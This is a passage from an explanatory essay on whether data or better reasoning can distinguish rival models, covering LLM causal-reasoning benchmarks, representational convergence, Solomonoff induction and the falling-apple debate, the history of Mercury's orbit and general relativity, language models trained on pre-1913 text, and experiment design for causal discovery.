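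*Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models did well on causal questions about common knowledge but struggled to discover new causal knowledge or to estimate the size of an effect. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) asked models to work out the causal links described in real documents, where writers often leave them implicit. The best model had an average F1 score of 0.535. A model that found half the true links, and was right about half the links it proposed, would score 0.5. The task is mainly a test of reading, because the writers already had a view about what caused what.

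Language models have improved greatly since those tests, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. A model can also answer wrongly because the data don't determine the answer. For example, if the data consist of two unnamed Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.6, no system can tell which one causes the other.

A fair test therefore needs questions that the data can answer. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes one called CORR2CAUSE, in which a model reads statements about correlations and must judge whether a causal claim follows from them. Suppose A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other, and there are no hidden causes. Unless two effects cancel exactly, A and B must both cause C. If C caused either of them, A and B would be correlated too. Someone can work this out without reading anything about A, B or C. The next section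 covers another kind of test, which uses models trained only on text from before a discovery.

### Ties that text leaves

Text doesn't contain the answer to a question that nobody has investigated. A language model that has read every paper on the interior of Uranus, for example, can't determine how much of the planet is rock, because the papers all depend on nearly the same few measurements.

Unreported experiments cause a different problem. Suppose 60 teams test a treatment that does nothing, and each has a 5% chance of a favourable result by luck. About three teams will get one. If only those three publish, the literature may look the same as if three teams had tested an effective treatment and all had succeeded. Missing details can matter just as much. For example, a report on the crab pacemakers that left out the temperature would be a poor basis for prediction.

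Some practical knowledge is never written down. The sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser in the early 1970s. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he reported that none had succeeded using written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. The builders did not always know which details of their design were essential, so they could not have recorded them all.

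When reports conflict, a model trained to predict text learns how often people make each claim. If 900 documents give one value for a quantity and 100 give another, a perfect predictor will give the first value nine times the probability of the second. That ratio doesn't measure how likely the first value is to be correct, especially if most of the 900 documents repeat a single source. A careful reader might do better by comparing the methods behind each value, but only if the documents describe them.

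Many causal claims in text also rest on observational data, so they share that data's ambiguity about causes. Hormone therapy after menopause is an example. In 1991 the epidemiologists Meir Stampfer and Graham Colditz pooled the available studies, nearly all of them observational, and estimated that women who took oestrogen had about half the usual risk of coronary heart disease. The following year, the American College of Physicians advised that women at increased risk of it were likely to benefit from hormones.

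The Women's Health Initiative then tested this in a randomised trial of 16,608 women in the United States, who took either oestrogen with a second hormone, progestin, or a placebo. In 2002 the investigators reported 164 cases of coronary heart disease among the 8,506 women on hormones and 122 among the 8,102 on the placebo, an increase in risk of about 29%. A companion trial of oestrogen alone, published in 2004, found no clear effect on heart disease. There was broad agreement in the medical literature of the 1990s that hormones protected the heart, so training a language model on more of that literature would mostly have reinforced this view.

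Hidden differences between users and non-users were only part of the explanation. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed one of the main observational studies, following women from the time they started hormones, as a trial would, and the apparent protection largely disappeared. The earlier analyses had given too little weight to heart attacks soon after women began treatment. The women in the trial were also older on average, and most were many years past menopause. The observational data therefore contained information that the published conclusions did not reflect, and a learner that had read only those conclusions could not have recovered it.

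### Same predictions, different representations

Two language models that predict text equally well might still represent it differently internally, just as two models of a population can agree on the average count but have different birth rates.

At each step, a language model turns the text so far, x, into a list of numbers, f(x). It also has a list g(y) for each token y (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The probability it gives to token y is

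p(y | x) = e^(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ e^(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results, and the sum runs over all tokens y′. Doubling the first entry of every f(x) and halving the first entry of every g(y) leaves every probability the same. More generally, any reversible linear change to the f lists can be offset by a matching change to the g lists, so no amount of text can distinguish the two versions.

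Under a condition called diversity, this is the only exact tie between the final representations of two models whose lists have the same length. The condition requires that the lists vary in every available dimension. Researchers often find parallel patterns in language models. For example, the step from "easy" to "easiest" may be parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) prove in *All or None* that, under suitable conditions, such a pattern appears either in all the models that give the same probabilities or in none of them.

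Separately trained models never give exactly the same probabilities, and the result does not carry over to models whose probabilities are only close. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra prediction error from using one model's probabilities when the outcomes follow the other's. Ordinary training on text is designed to reduce this kind of error. They constructed pairs of models whose KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 while their representations remained almost completely unrelated.

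This can happen because KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely outcomes. Suppose two models classify a photograph of a cat:

| | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 99.98% | 0.019% | 0.001% |
| Second model | 99.98% | 0.001% | 0.019% |

The KL divergence is only about 0.0005, but the first model treats the cat as more like a dog and the second as more like a ship. The difference could matter if an intervention made a rare outcome common.

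Nielsen and colleagues also trained pairs of image classifiers. In one pair, the first network placed trucks between cars and ships, while the second placed them between cars and horses. The networks had similar error on test images, but their predictions were not nearly identical, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. In simpler experiments, wider networks tended to learn more similar representations.

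Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) prove in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* that a stricter measure of closeness does guarantee similar representations. This measure, logit distance, compares the models' logits (the centred values of f(x)·g(y)), so it takes account of unlikely outcomes. A small KL divergence guarantees a small logit distance only if no probability is too close to zero, and even then the guarantee is weak. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the upper bound on the squared logit distance is at least 23 million times the KL divergence, so even a KL divergence of 0.0001 would barely limit the logit distance.

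The choice of measure made a large difference to what "student" networks learned from a "teacher" that recognised bird species and features such as crest colour. Students that matched the teacher's probabilities by minimising KL divergence learned the species, but a linear probe of their representations identified the features hardly better than chance. Students that matched the logits were slightly less accurate on species, but the best version came within 17 percentage points of the teacher on the features. These experiments used images, so they don't show how much separately trained language models differ.

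The theorems also concern only the final representation of the text. If nobody had run the supplement trial, people might have written the same things whether or not the supplement worked. Two language models could then agree on every probability and representation without either containing the answer to whether the supplement works.

### Do separately trained models converge?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. They reason that each additional task rules out some representations, so few remain that would let a network do many tasks. If they are right, a large and varied enough record might be compatible with only one model.

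"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" found that, among 78 vision models, the more capable ones represented images more similarly. It also compared vision and language models using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, it identified the ten others that the vision model represented most similarly, then counted how many of their captions were also among the ten closest to the original image's caption in the language model. Better language models tended to share more of these neighbours with vision models.

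Later studies disagree about how far this similarity extends. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some measures of similarity rise by chance as networks get wider or deeper. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs of images and captions and measuring the similarity that remained. After the correction, the correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares the overall arrangement of the data, but stayed near 0.85 for a measure based on shared neighbours. They conclude that models are converging on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them.

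*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. When the pool grew from 1,024 images to 15 million, the share of the ten nearest neighbours that a vision model and a language model had in common fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. With so many images, the vision model might match a car with another in the same pose, while the language model matched it with another of the same make. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours.

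In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the number of shared neighbours falls at least partly because the larger pool tests finer distinctions. They also find that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a trend because it is applied to the best match among all pairs of layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, overall similarity still increased with the size of the language model. They therefore regard convergence in the overall arrangement as an open question.

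Even complete agreement between models wouldn't prove that the data determine the model, because shared training data and design could also produce it. Koepke and colleagues say that broad agreement about categories is "expected from overlapping internet data". Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that language models with random, untrained weights had an average similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Untrained networks have learned nothing about the world, so their similarity must come from their design, the inputs or the similarity measure. Usama and Chang did not apply a correction like Gröger and colleagues', so the scores may be inflated.

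Shi and colleagues prove for two simple kinds of model that the training procedure or objective affects which similarities appear reliably across training runs. Several of their predictions failed in more realistic networks, so the theory is not yet a full explanation. But the networks trained on planetary orbits also illustrate how agreement can depend on training choices. If researchers had always given them a context of a hundred past positions instead of two, the networks might all have agreed on ellipses, but that would not have shown that the orbits ruled out a model based on forces.

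*Reality and Practice* points out that, in Huh and colleagues' mathematical analysis, the models converge on a statistic of how often things occur together in the data. The three Gaussian models of X and Y all give the same value for any such statistic, despite their different causal links. Networks could therefore converge on it perfectly and still wrongly predict what happens when someone sets X.

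## Whether better reasoning can replace missing data

The networks trained on orbits did not learn everything they could from their records, and neither did the epidemiologists who gave too little weight to early heart attacks among women on hormones. A better reasoner might therefore need much less data than people or current networks do. People have long argued about how much less, using the example of a video of a falling apple.

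### Three frames of an apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *That Alien Message*, tells a story about a world where Einsteins are common. Its people receive a message in flickering stars, as a series of grids of about four million bits each, ten years apart. By the third grid they have worked out much of the physics of the senders' world. Yudkowsky's moral is that humans use only a tiny part of the evidence in what they see. He adds that an ideal reasoner with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. The argument has four steps:

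1. The laws of physics are simple. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein had any use for it.
2. An ideal reasoner considers every hypothesis that a computer could run, and gives simpler ones more weight.
3. Each bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. That is a generous limit, because a million useful bits could in principle single out one hypothesis among 2^1,000,000.
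4. General relativity would therefore be in play after very little data.

Yudkowsky writes that after three frames general relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", perhaps ranked below Newton's theory. He doesn't claim that the frames would establish it. A reasoner that weighs every computable hypothesis already has general relativity on its list before it sees any frames, so the claim, taken literally, is true without them. It is interesting only if the frames raise the theory's weight substantially.

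At 30 frames a second, the apple falls 1.1 cm further between the second and third frames than between the first and second. This difference gives one number, the acceleration. If a pixel covers a millimetre and each position is off by about a pixel, the acceleration is uncertain by about 22%. Any three positions fit some constant acceleration exactly, so the reasoner needs a fourth frame to check that the acceleration is constant. It also doesn't know the size of the apple or the time between frames, unless it can infer them from something else in the picture.

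A longer video would help little. Under Newton's law, the pull grows slightly as the apple nears the Earth's centre, but over a fall of one metre this shifts the apple by only about 50 nanometres, or one twenty-thousandth of a pixel. The relativistic corrections are of order 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than a tenth of the width of a proton. Constant downward acceleration, Newton's gravity and Einstein's gravity therefore give practically the same pixels.

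The computational physicist who writes as titotal replied mainly to the stronger reading of Yudkowsky's claim, in which the frames would make Newton's theory highly probable and general relativity fairly probable. Many other explanations fit the apple's fall. The camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground could pull on everything with a constant force, or objects could speed up unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple.

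A video of two apples falling side by side would seem to count against Newton's theory of gravity, because the apples don't visibly attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, while titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons. Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in the 1790s, but he needed heavy lead balls and a delicate balance shielded from draughts. No amount of reasoning about the video could replace that measurement.

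Yudkowsky had already accepted part of this, writing that a reasoner can't learn anything from a bit about a quantity that the bit isn't correlated with across the worlds the reasoner thinks probable. His defenders look for an indirect correlation. They argue that apples and grass depend on chemistry and sunlight, which a purely Newtonian world might not support, so a reasoner that searched all simple universes for one with apples might favour something like the real laws. The two pictures in titotal's essay challenge this argument, because both were computer graphics made by programs that contained neither theory of gravity. One commenter replied that a program able to draw a convincing apple is more complicated than the laws of physics. Whether that answers the objection depends on how the reasoner measures complexity.

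### Every program, weighted by length

Ray Solomonoff described an ideal reasoner of this kind in the 1960s. *Solomonoff induction* considers every computer program that gives probabilities for a stream of data. A program of L bits starts with a weight of 2^(−L), so one that is ten bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times the weight. As the data arrive, the method multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program gave those data, and predicts the next bit from the weighted average of the programs' predictions. No computer can do this exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will ever produce an answer. The starting weights are a prior and play the same role as the penalty in regularisation.

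However, the programs have to predict pixels, and a law of physics alone does not. A program based on general relativity must also specify a planet, an apple, a light source, a camera, and how the camera turns light into numbers. Commenters on titotal's essay pointed out that the rules linking the laws to pixels also add to the program's length. One guessed that the fundamental laws would fit in less than a kilobyte, and allowed about a megabyte for these rules.

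Suppose the physics program takes 8 million bits in total, and a graphics program that moves a red patch down the screen takes 2 million. The graphics program then starts with 2^6,000,000 times the weight. Each bit that the physics program saves in describing the frames doubles its relative weight, so it has to save 6 million bits to reach equal weight. Three uncompressed frames of 640 by 480 pixels contain about 22 million bits, so a saving of that size isn't obviously impossible. But much of that data is sensor noise, or detail that both programs would describe equally well. Nobody has worked out the real program lengths. The simplicity of the laws therefore does not determine how soon an ideal reasoner would favour them.

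More video would help the physics program overtake the graphics program, because its linking rules have to be encoded only once and it can save bits on every new scene. But more video would not help general relativity overtake Newton's theory as long as both predict the same pixels.

### What Solomonoff's bound covers

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that his method makes a limited total amount of error. Suppose the data come from a process that a program of K bits can describe. Let p be the true probability that the next bit is a 1, given the data so far, and let q be the probability that Solomonoff's method gives it. Then, however long the stream,

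expected total of (q − p)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K.

The proof starts from the true program's weight in the average, which is at least 2^(−K). The method therefore gives any stream at least 2^(−K) times its true probability, so its total expected logarithmic loss is at most K ln 2 greater than the true program's. The expected extra loss at each step is at least 2(q − p)². Adding up the steps and dividing by two gives the bound.

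If K is 10,000 bits, the total is at most about 3,466. Over a video of a billion bits, the average squared error per bit would be less than four millionths. Giving 50–50 odds on a bit that was certain would produce a squared error of 0.25, so the bound allows fewer than 14,000 such mistakes on average. No practical learner has a guarantee this strong, which is a good reason to take Yudkowsky's view of wasted evidence seriously.

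The bound does not limit when the errors can come. A webcam could watch an apple hang from a branch for a year, and the method could still make some of its errors on the day the apple fell. More importantly, the bound covers only predictions about bits that arrive. In the earlier controller example, the action always equalled the state. The two models gave different predictions for what would happen if someone reversed the action (from a state of 10, the first predicted 1 and the second 7), but they gave every possible record the same probability. Their lengths therefore fix their relative weight, and no record can change it. If the second program is ten bits shorter, Solomonoff's method will always favour it by 1,024 to 1 and will forecast about 7, even if the first is true.

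This mistake adds nothing to the total in the bound, because nobody in the recorded stream reverses the action. If somebody later did, the outcomes would enter the stream and soon correct the weights, but too late for anyone who had already acted on the first forecast.

The lengths also depend on the programming language. Adding an interpreter lets a program written in one language run in another, so the shortest descriptions in the new language are longer by at most the interpreter's length. If the interpreter is 2,000 bits long, K rises from 10,000 to at most 12,000, and the bound rises to at most about 4,159. The difference hardly matters for predicting a long stream.

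When models fit the data equally well, the language used to describe them can permanently decide which ranks as simpler. According to titotal, Newton's law is simpler than Einstein's equations because it takes far fewer symbols to write out. A commenter replied that Einstein's equations are also short for a reasoner as used to curved geometry as we are to flat. Flat space seems to add nothing to the description only because we rarely specify it. Neither language is the correct one, and data on which the theories agree can't settle the ranking.

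The problem gets worse for an agent that acts on its predictions. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in 2015 that some choices of language make an agent built on Solomonoff's method stick to an arbitrary policy for as long as it expects a little reward. In effect, the language makes the agent nearly certain that departing from the policy would permanently end all reward, so it never departs and never learns whether that is true.

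### Mercury's orbit

Astronomers faced a real version of this problem before general relativity. Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that turns by about 575 arcseconds a century relative to the stars (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The pull of the other planets accounts for about 532 of these. Urbain Le Verrier reported the discrepancy in 1859, and later work put it at 43 arcseconds.

One explanation was unseen matter near the Sun. Astronomers had looked for a planet they called Vulcan, but by 1908 eclipse photographs had made one of sufficient mass very unlikely. Hugo von Seeliger proposed in 1906 that the matter was the cloud of dust that reflects sunlight as a faint glow called the zodiacal light. Asaph Hall had instead suggested in 1894 that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 rather than exactly 2.

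Writing an exponent with nine digits takes about 30 bits. A reasoner that favored shorter theories and had only Mercury's orbit to explain would therefore prefer Hall's law to general relativity in any language where general relativity takes over 30 bits more to write than Newton's law. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, similarly suspects that an AI driven by compression would have patched Newton's theory with something like Vulcan.

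By 1911 there was already evidence against Hall's law, because it also applies to the Moon. It would turn the Moon's orbit by an extra 138 arcseconds a century, and Ernest Brown's calculations from 1903 onwards ruled out so large an effect. It also turns every orbit by the same angle per revolution, which comes to about 17 arcseconds a century for Venus and 10 for the Earth. General relativity predicts 8.6 and 3.8, and later measurements agree with it. A good enough reasoner could have rejected Hall's law from the lunar records alone.

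Reasoning could also expose a conflict that the orbits did not. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, but Einstein's special relativity of 1905 allows no influence to travel faster than light. A physicist could see from this that Newton's theory needed replacing, even if it had fitted every orbit perfectly.

But more than one consistent theory could replace Newton's. Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity in 1912, and a revised version in 1913, that was compatible with special relativity and reduced to Newton's law for weak gravity. In the revised version, as in Einstein's theory, all bodies fall at the same rate and clocks run slower near a heavy object. The two theories give different predictions for orbits and starlight.

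| | Extra turning of Mercury's orbit, arcseconds a century | Bending of starlight at the Sun's edge, arcseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's law with dust | 43, if the dust is adjusted to fit | 0, or 0.87 if light falls as matter does |
| Hall's law | 43, with the exponent adjusted to fit | 0, or 0.87 if light falls as matter does |
| Nordström's revised theory | −7 | 0 |
| General relativity | 43, with nothing to adjust | 1.75 |

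Mercury's orbit alone could not rule out Nordström's theory, because a heavier dust cloud could have supplied the missing 50 arcseconds. Deciding between Nordström's theory and Einstein's took a different kind of evidence. At the eclipse of 1919, British expeditions measured the bending of starlight as 1.98 arcseconds in Brazil and 1.61 on the island of Príncipe. A third telescope gave about 0.9, which the astronomers discounted because its images were poorly focused. Radio measurements have since matched Einstein's prediction to better than one part in a thousand. Harold Jeffreys also argued in 1919 that dust heavy enough to explain Mercury's orbit would reflect more sunlight than anyone saw.

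The history supports both sides of the apple argument. Zahavy recounts that Einstein and Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations in 1913, then dropped them because they wrongly concluded that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law. The mistake delayed them by about two years, and a better reasoner could have avoided it with no new data. But that reasoner would still have had to choose between Einstein's theory and Nordström's without a measurement of the bending of starlight, which nobody had made in 1913.

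### Models trained on old text

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a language model only on knowledge from before 1911 and testing whether it could discover general relativity. Hassabis regards this as a test of general intelligence in AI, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*.

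*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that prompts telling a current model to pretend that the year is, say, 1911 do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly related to the question. Several teams have therefore trained models from scratch on old text.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a language model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. As 张 describes the tests, Hla gave the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an accelerating lift, who cannot tell acceleration from gravity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of a light quantum. However, it failed most of the time and did not develop its occasional good ideas.

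We can learn little from this about what a much better reasoner could do, because the model is weak. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compared several historical models on multiple-choice science questions written for schoolchildren. Most have four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Latest text | Parameters, billions | Easier questions | Harder questions |
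|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's model | 1900 | 3.3 | 37% | 24% |
| TypewriterLM, trained by Luo and colleagues | 1913 | 7.2 | 43% | 28% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 | 56% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B, a small modern model | 2025 | 4 | 77% | 52% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the older models because some of the questions assume knowledge that postdates their training data. Even so, a model that scores no better than chance on the harder questions was unlikely to discover quantum mechanics.

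In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a larger model, Talkie-1930, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. That text extends past 1915, when general relativity was published, so the model cannot test whether a model would discover the theory. The team instead tested models of this kind on programming in Python, a language from 1991, by showing them a few example functions and allowing 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved only problems that needed a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is a modest success, but it goes beyond anything in the training text.

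Leakage makes even the successes hard to interpret, since one leaked paragraph about curved spacetime could spoil a test of discovery. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents that looked too modern, yet an earlier version of Talkie could describe Franklin Roosevelt's legislation of the 1930s, and the 13-billion-parameter version contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later facts can enter through a wrongly dated document or a modern introduction to an old book. They can also enter after the main training, because the team used current Claude models to judge Talkie's answers and produce practice conversations.

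Luo and colleagues took stricter precautions with TypewriterLM. When they trained it to follow instructions, for example, they accepted an answer only if its words, apart from common ones such as "the", came from a passage written before 1914. They acknowledge that some leakage probably remains.

Their corpus also falls far short of the evidence Einstein had. Books make up more than 99% of its 54 billion tokens, and papers from the Royal Society about 0.1%. All the text is in English, while Einstein and many of the physicists he read published in German. If TypewriterLM failed to find general relativity, we could not tell whether it had reasoned badly or its training data had lacked the relevant physics.

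Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, expects language models to fail for a more basic reason. He argues that they are good at finding patterns in data and increasingly good at deducing consequences, but cannot make the "jump" from experience to new axioms. For example, Newton's theory fitted almost all observations, so a learner would have had little error to reduce. Einstein instead imagined what a falling person would feel, and concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same. Zahavy thinks that to make such a jump, an AI would need a world model in which it could act, for instance by cutting the cable of a simulated lift.

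Zahavy's history shows how Einstein found general relativity, but it doesn't show that no system could find it from text. The conflict between Newton's gravity and special relativity was in the literature, and Zahavy himself thinks an AI could plausibly notice it. A simulated lift, meanwhile, behaves as its builders or its training data make it behave, so if gravity and acceleration differed slightly in the simulation, the AI would learn something false.

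Hassabis's test would not isolate the jump. Einstein published the equivalence of gravity and acceleration in 1907 and developed it in a 1911 paper, so a complete corpus would probably contain the idea. Hla's prompt about the lift also revealed much of it. Zahavy believes that a current language model could plausibly derive general relativity if given all of Einstein's physical assumptions, so a successful result could be consistent with both his view and Hassabis's.

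Another group has proposed a more elaborate "Einstein Test". A committee would choose a past breakthrough and give the AI the knowledge that preceded it. The AI could then ask for the results of any experiment that was feasible at the time, and human assistants would look them up or run the experiment. This would better test whether an AI can do science, but it would be a worse test of whether reasoning can replace data, because the AI could request the data it was missing. Nobody has reported a model that passes either test.

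### Proofs need no new measurements

AI systems have made faster progress in mathematics. In May 2026, according to 张, an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the planetary-orbit experiment, considers this a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force, although it also built on ideas already in the literature.

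This is some evidence against the view that AI can only recombine what it has read, though Zahavy restricts his proposal to the physical sciences. It also makes Yudkowsky's weaker claim more plausible, because a system that can invent useful mathematics might well write down Einstein's equations as one possibility among many.

Success with theorems is much weaker evidence that an AI system could tell which possibility is true of the world. Farmer (2026), in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics*, rejects the inference that physics is next because AI has succeeded with theorems. A proof follows from axioms that the mathematician already has, so a system that fails to find one lacks skill or computing time, not measurements. Two theories of gravity, however, can both be free of contradictions and still make different predictions about the Sun, so choosing between them requires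 measurements.

Better reasoning can show that the available information leaves a question open, but answering it may still take new data, as happened in geometry. For two thousand years, mathematicians tried to prove Euclid's parallel postulate from his other axioms. The postulate implies that the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians showed that no such proof is possible, because geometries in which the postulate is false are just as consistent as Euclid's. To find out which geometry holds near the Sun, physicists had to measure light that had passed close to it.

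## Choosing data that separate the rival models

Physicists settled the choice between Nordström's theory of gravity and Einstein's by measuring the bending of starlight, which the two theories predicted differently. Likewise, when several models fit the recorded data equally well, the measurements that can separate them are those for which their predictions differ by more than the noise.

Suppose two models predict readings that differ by Δ, and each reading has an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ. If one of the models is right, each reading adds on average

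Δ²/(2σ²)

to the natural logarithm of the odds in its favour. Odds of 1,000 to 1 correspond to a logarithm of about 6.9. If Δ is 0.1σ, each reading adds only 0.005, so it takes about 1,380 readings to reach those odds. If Δ is 2σ, each reading adds 2, and four are enough.

These figures are averages, so a particular set of readings may give stronger or weaker evidence. When the expected logarithm is 6.9, there is about a 3% chance that the readings favour the wrong model. The formula also assumes that the instrument has no bias. If Δ is 0.1σ, an instrument that reads 0.1σ too high can make the readings match the wrong model on average, and taking more of them will strengthen the evidence for that model. The same bias has little effect when Δ is 2σ.

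In the earlier example of two decaying substances, one model had two rates of 1 and the other had rates of 0.9 and 1.1. If each reading of the total has an error of 0.02, it takes about 410 readings at t = 1 to reach odds of 1,000 to 1. At t = 2, where the two curves are furthest apart, it takes about 190. Changing the experiment saves far more readings than changing the timing. If a chemist removes the second substance at the start and measures the first at t = 1, four readings are enough.

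### Expected information gain

With many models and many possible experiments, researchers need a score for comparing the experiments before they run any. The *expected information gain* of an experiment is the average amount by which its result will reduce the uncertainty about which model is right. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each model and the sum runs over all of them. Three equally likely models have an entropy of 1.58 bits, and a single certain one has an entropy of zero. The calculation goes as follows.

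1. Start with the current probability of each model.
2. Simulate results of the proposed experiment from each model, in proportion to its probability.
3. For each simulated result, update the models' probabilities as if it had really happened, and calculate the new entropy.
4. Subtract the average new entropy from the current one.
5. Repeat this for every candidate experiment, and run the one with the highest gain for its cost.

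The three Gaussian models, in which X causes Y, Y causes X, or a hidden variable causes both, predict the same record, so more passive observation has an expected information gain of zero. If the models are equally likely, their entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Setting X, with enough repetitions to make the answer clear, shows whether X causes Y. With probability ⅓ it does, and no uncertainty remains. Otherwise two equally likely models remain, with an entropy of 1 bit. The expected gain is therefore 1.58 − ⅔, or about 0.92 bits. Setting Y alone has the same expected gain. Setting both at once gains nothing, because neither variable can then respond to the other.

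An observation can be unpredictable and still yield no information gain about which model is right. Nobody can predict a fair coin toss, but if every model gives heads a 50% chance, the result is not evidence for one model over another.

For models that are slow to run, the third step takes a lot of computation because it requires the probability of each simulated result under every model. A common shortcut is to choose the experiment that maximizes the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which shrinks the volume of parameter space that fits the data. Fisher-based methods assume that the uncertainty forms a bell curve around the best fit, and sloppy models often violate that assumption. *Trajectory-oriented Bayesian experiment design versus Fisher A-optimal design* compared a full Bayesian method with a related Fisher shortcut on a 12-parameter model of transport inside cells. The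 Bayesian method clearly reduced the uncertainty of both the parameters and the predictions more. The data came from the model itself, so the comparison does not show how either method performs when the model is wrong.

### Which data break which tie

The ties in earlier sections need different kinds of data, some of which may already exist.

| What the record leaves open | Kind of data that breaks the tie | Example | Could it already be in an archive? |
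|---|---|---|---|
| How fast species arose and died out | A new variable | Fossils, or mutations if they accumulate at births | Yes, in museums and gene databases |
| The birth and death rates behind an average curve | Finer resolution | Repeated counts that preserve the scatter | Yes, if someone kept the original counts |
| How one crab's nerve circuit copes with heat | A rare regime | Recordings of that crab at high temperatures | Rarely, because someone must have warmed the same animal |
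| Whether a school improves exam results | A natural experiment | Places allocated by lottery | Yes, if someone also followed the losers |
| What a controller's actions do | Varied actions | Logs from an operator with different habits | Often |
| Whether X causes Y or a hidden variable causes both | A direct intervention | Setting X | Only if someone has already run the experiment and reported it |
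| Where a boat would have drifted on another heading in the same current | None, without a further assumption | The same current never carries the boat twice | No |

A learner that cannot run experiments can still choose which records to read. For example, the nitrate and sulphate measurements that narrowed down the models of the Spanish spring could have helped any hydrologist who found them in an archive. The learner can calculate the expected information gain of an unread file just as it would for an experiment, if it knows what was measured and under what conditions.

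Differences between places or individuals can sometimes substitute for an intervention. A hydrologist cannot warm a valley, but can compare it with warmer valleys. This works only if the same law holds in all the valleys and the differences between them are recorded. An unrecorded difference in the rock, for example, could be mistaken for an effect of temperature.

### How many interventions a causal graph needs

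A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable that it directly affects. One way to find the arrows is to test each pair of variables while holding all the others fixed, but the number of combinations grows rapidly as variables are added. In *N−1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2004) report that testing every pair this way could take 295,245 experiments for ten genes with three levels of activity each, and prove that nine are enough. More generally, if N is more than two, N variables need at most N − 1 experiments that each randomise one variable.

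The number is so much smaller because each experiment also gives information about the variables it leaves alone. Randomising X shows which variables respond to X, and the associations among the others still show which pairs have a direct link, though often not its direction. But randomising X also cuts it off from its usual causes. If Y does not respond to X, the experiment therefore does not show whether Y causes X or neither causes the other, and a later experiment on Y is needed to find out.

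The proof relies on several assumptions:

- No hidden variable affects more than one of the recorded ones.
- There are no feedback loops.
- No two effects cancel exactly, so a direct link always leaves an association.
- Researchers can randomise any variable.
- Each experiment supplies enough data to detect every association without error.

Choosing each experiment based on earlier results cannot reduce the worst case below N − 1 experiments, though it may help on average. With a lucky first choice, one experiment can be enough for three variables.

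Randomising several variables at once reduces the number of experiments much further. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) proves that about log₂N + 1 experiments are then enough for N variables, under similar assumptions. Eight variables need four experiments instead of seven. The variables can be numbered in binary from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, the second uses the second digit, and the third uses the third. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises one of them and leaves the other free to respond. The fourth experiment, passive observation, is necessary because the first three all randomise variable 111, which hides what affects it. For 1,000 variables, the same method takes ten experiments instead of 999.

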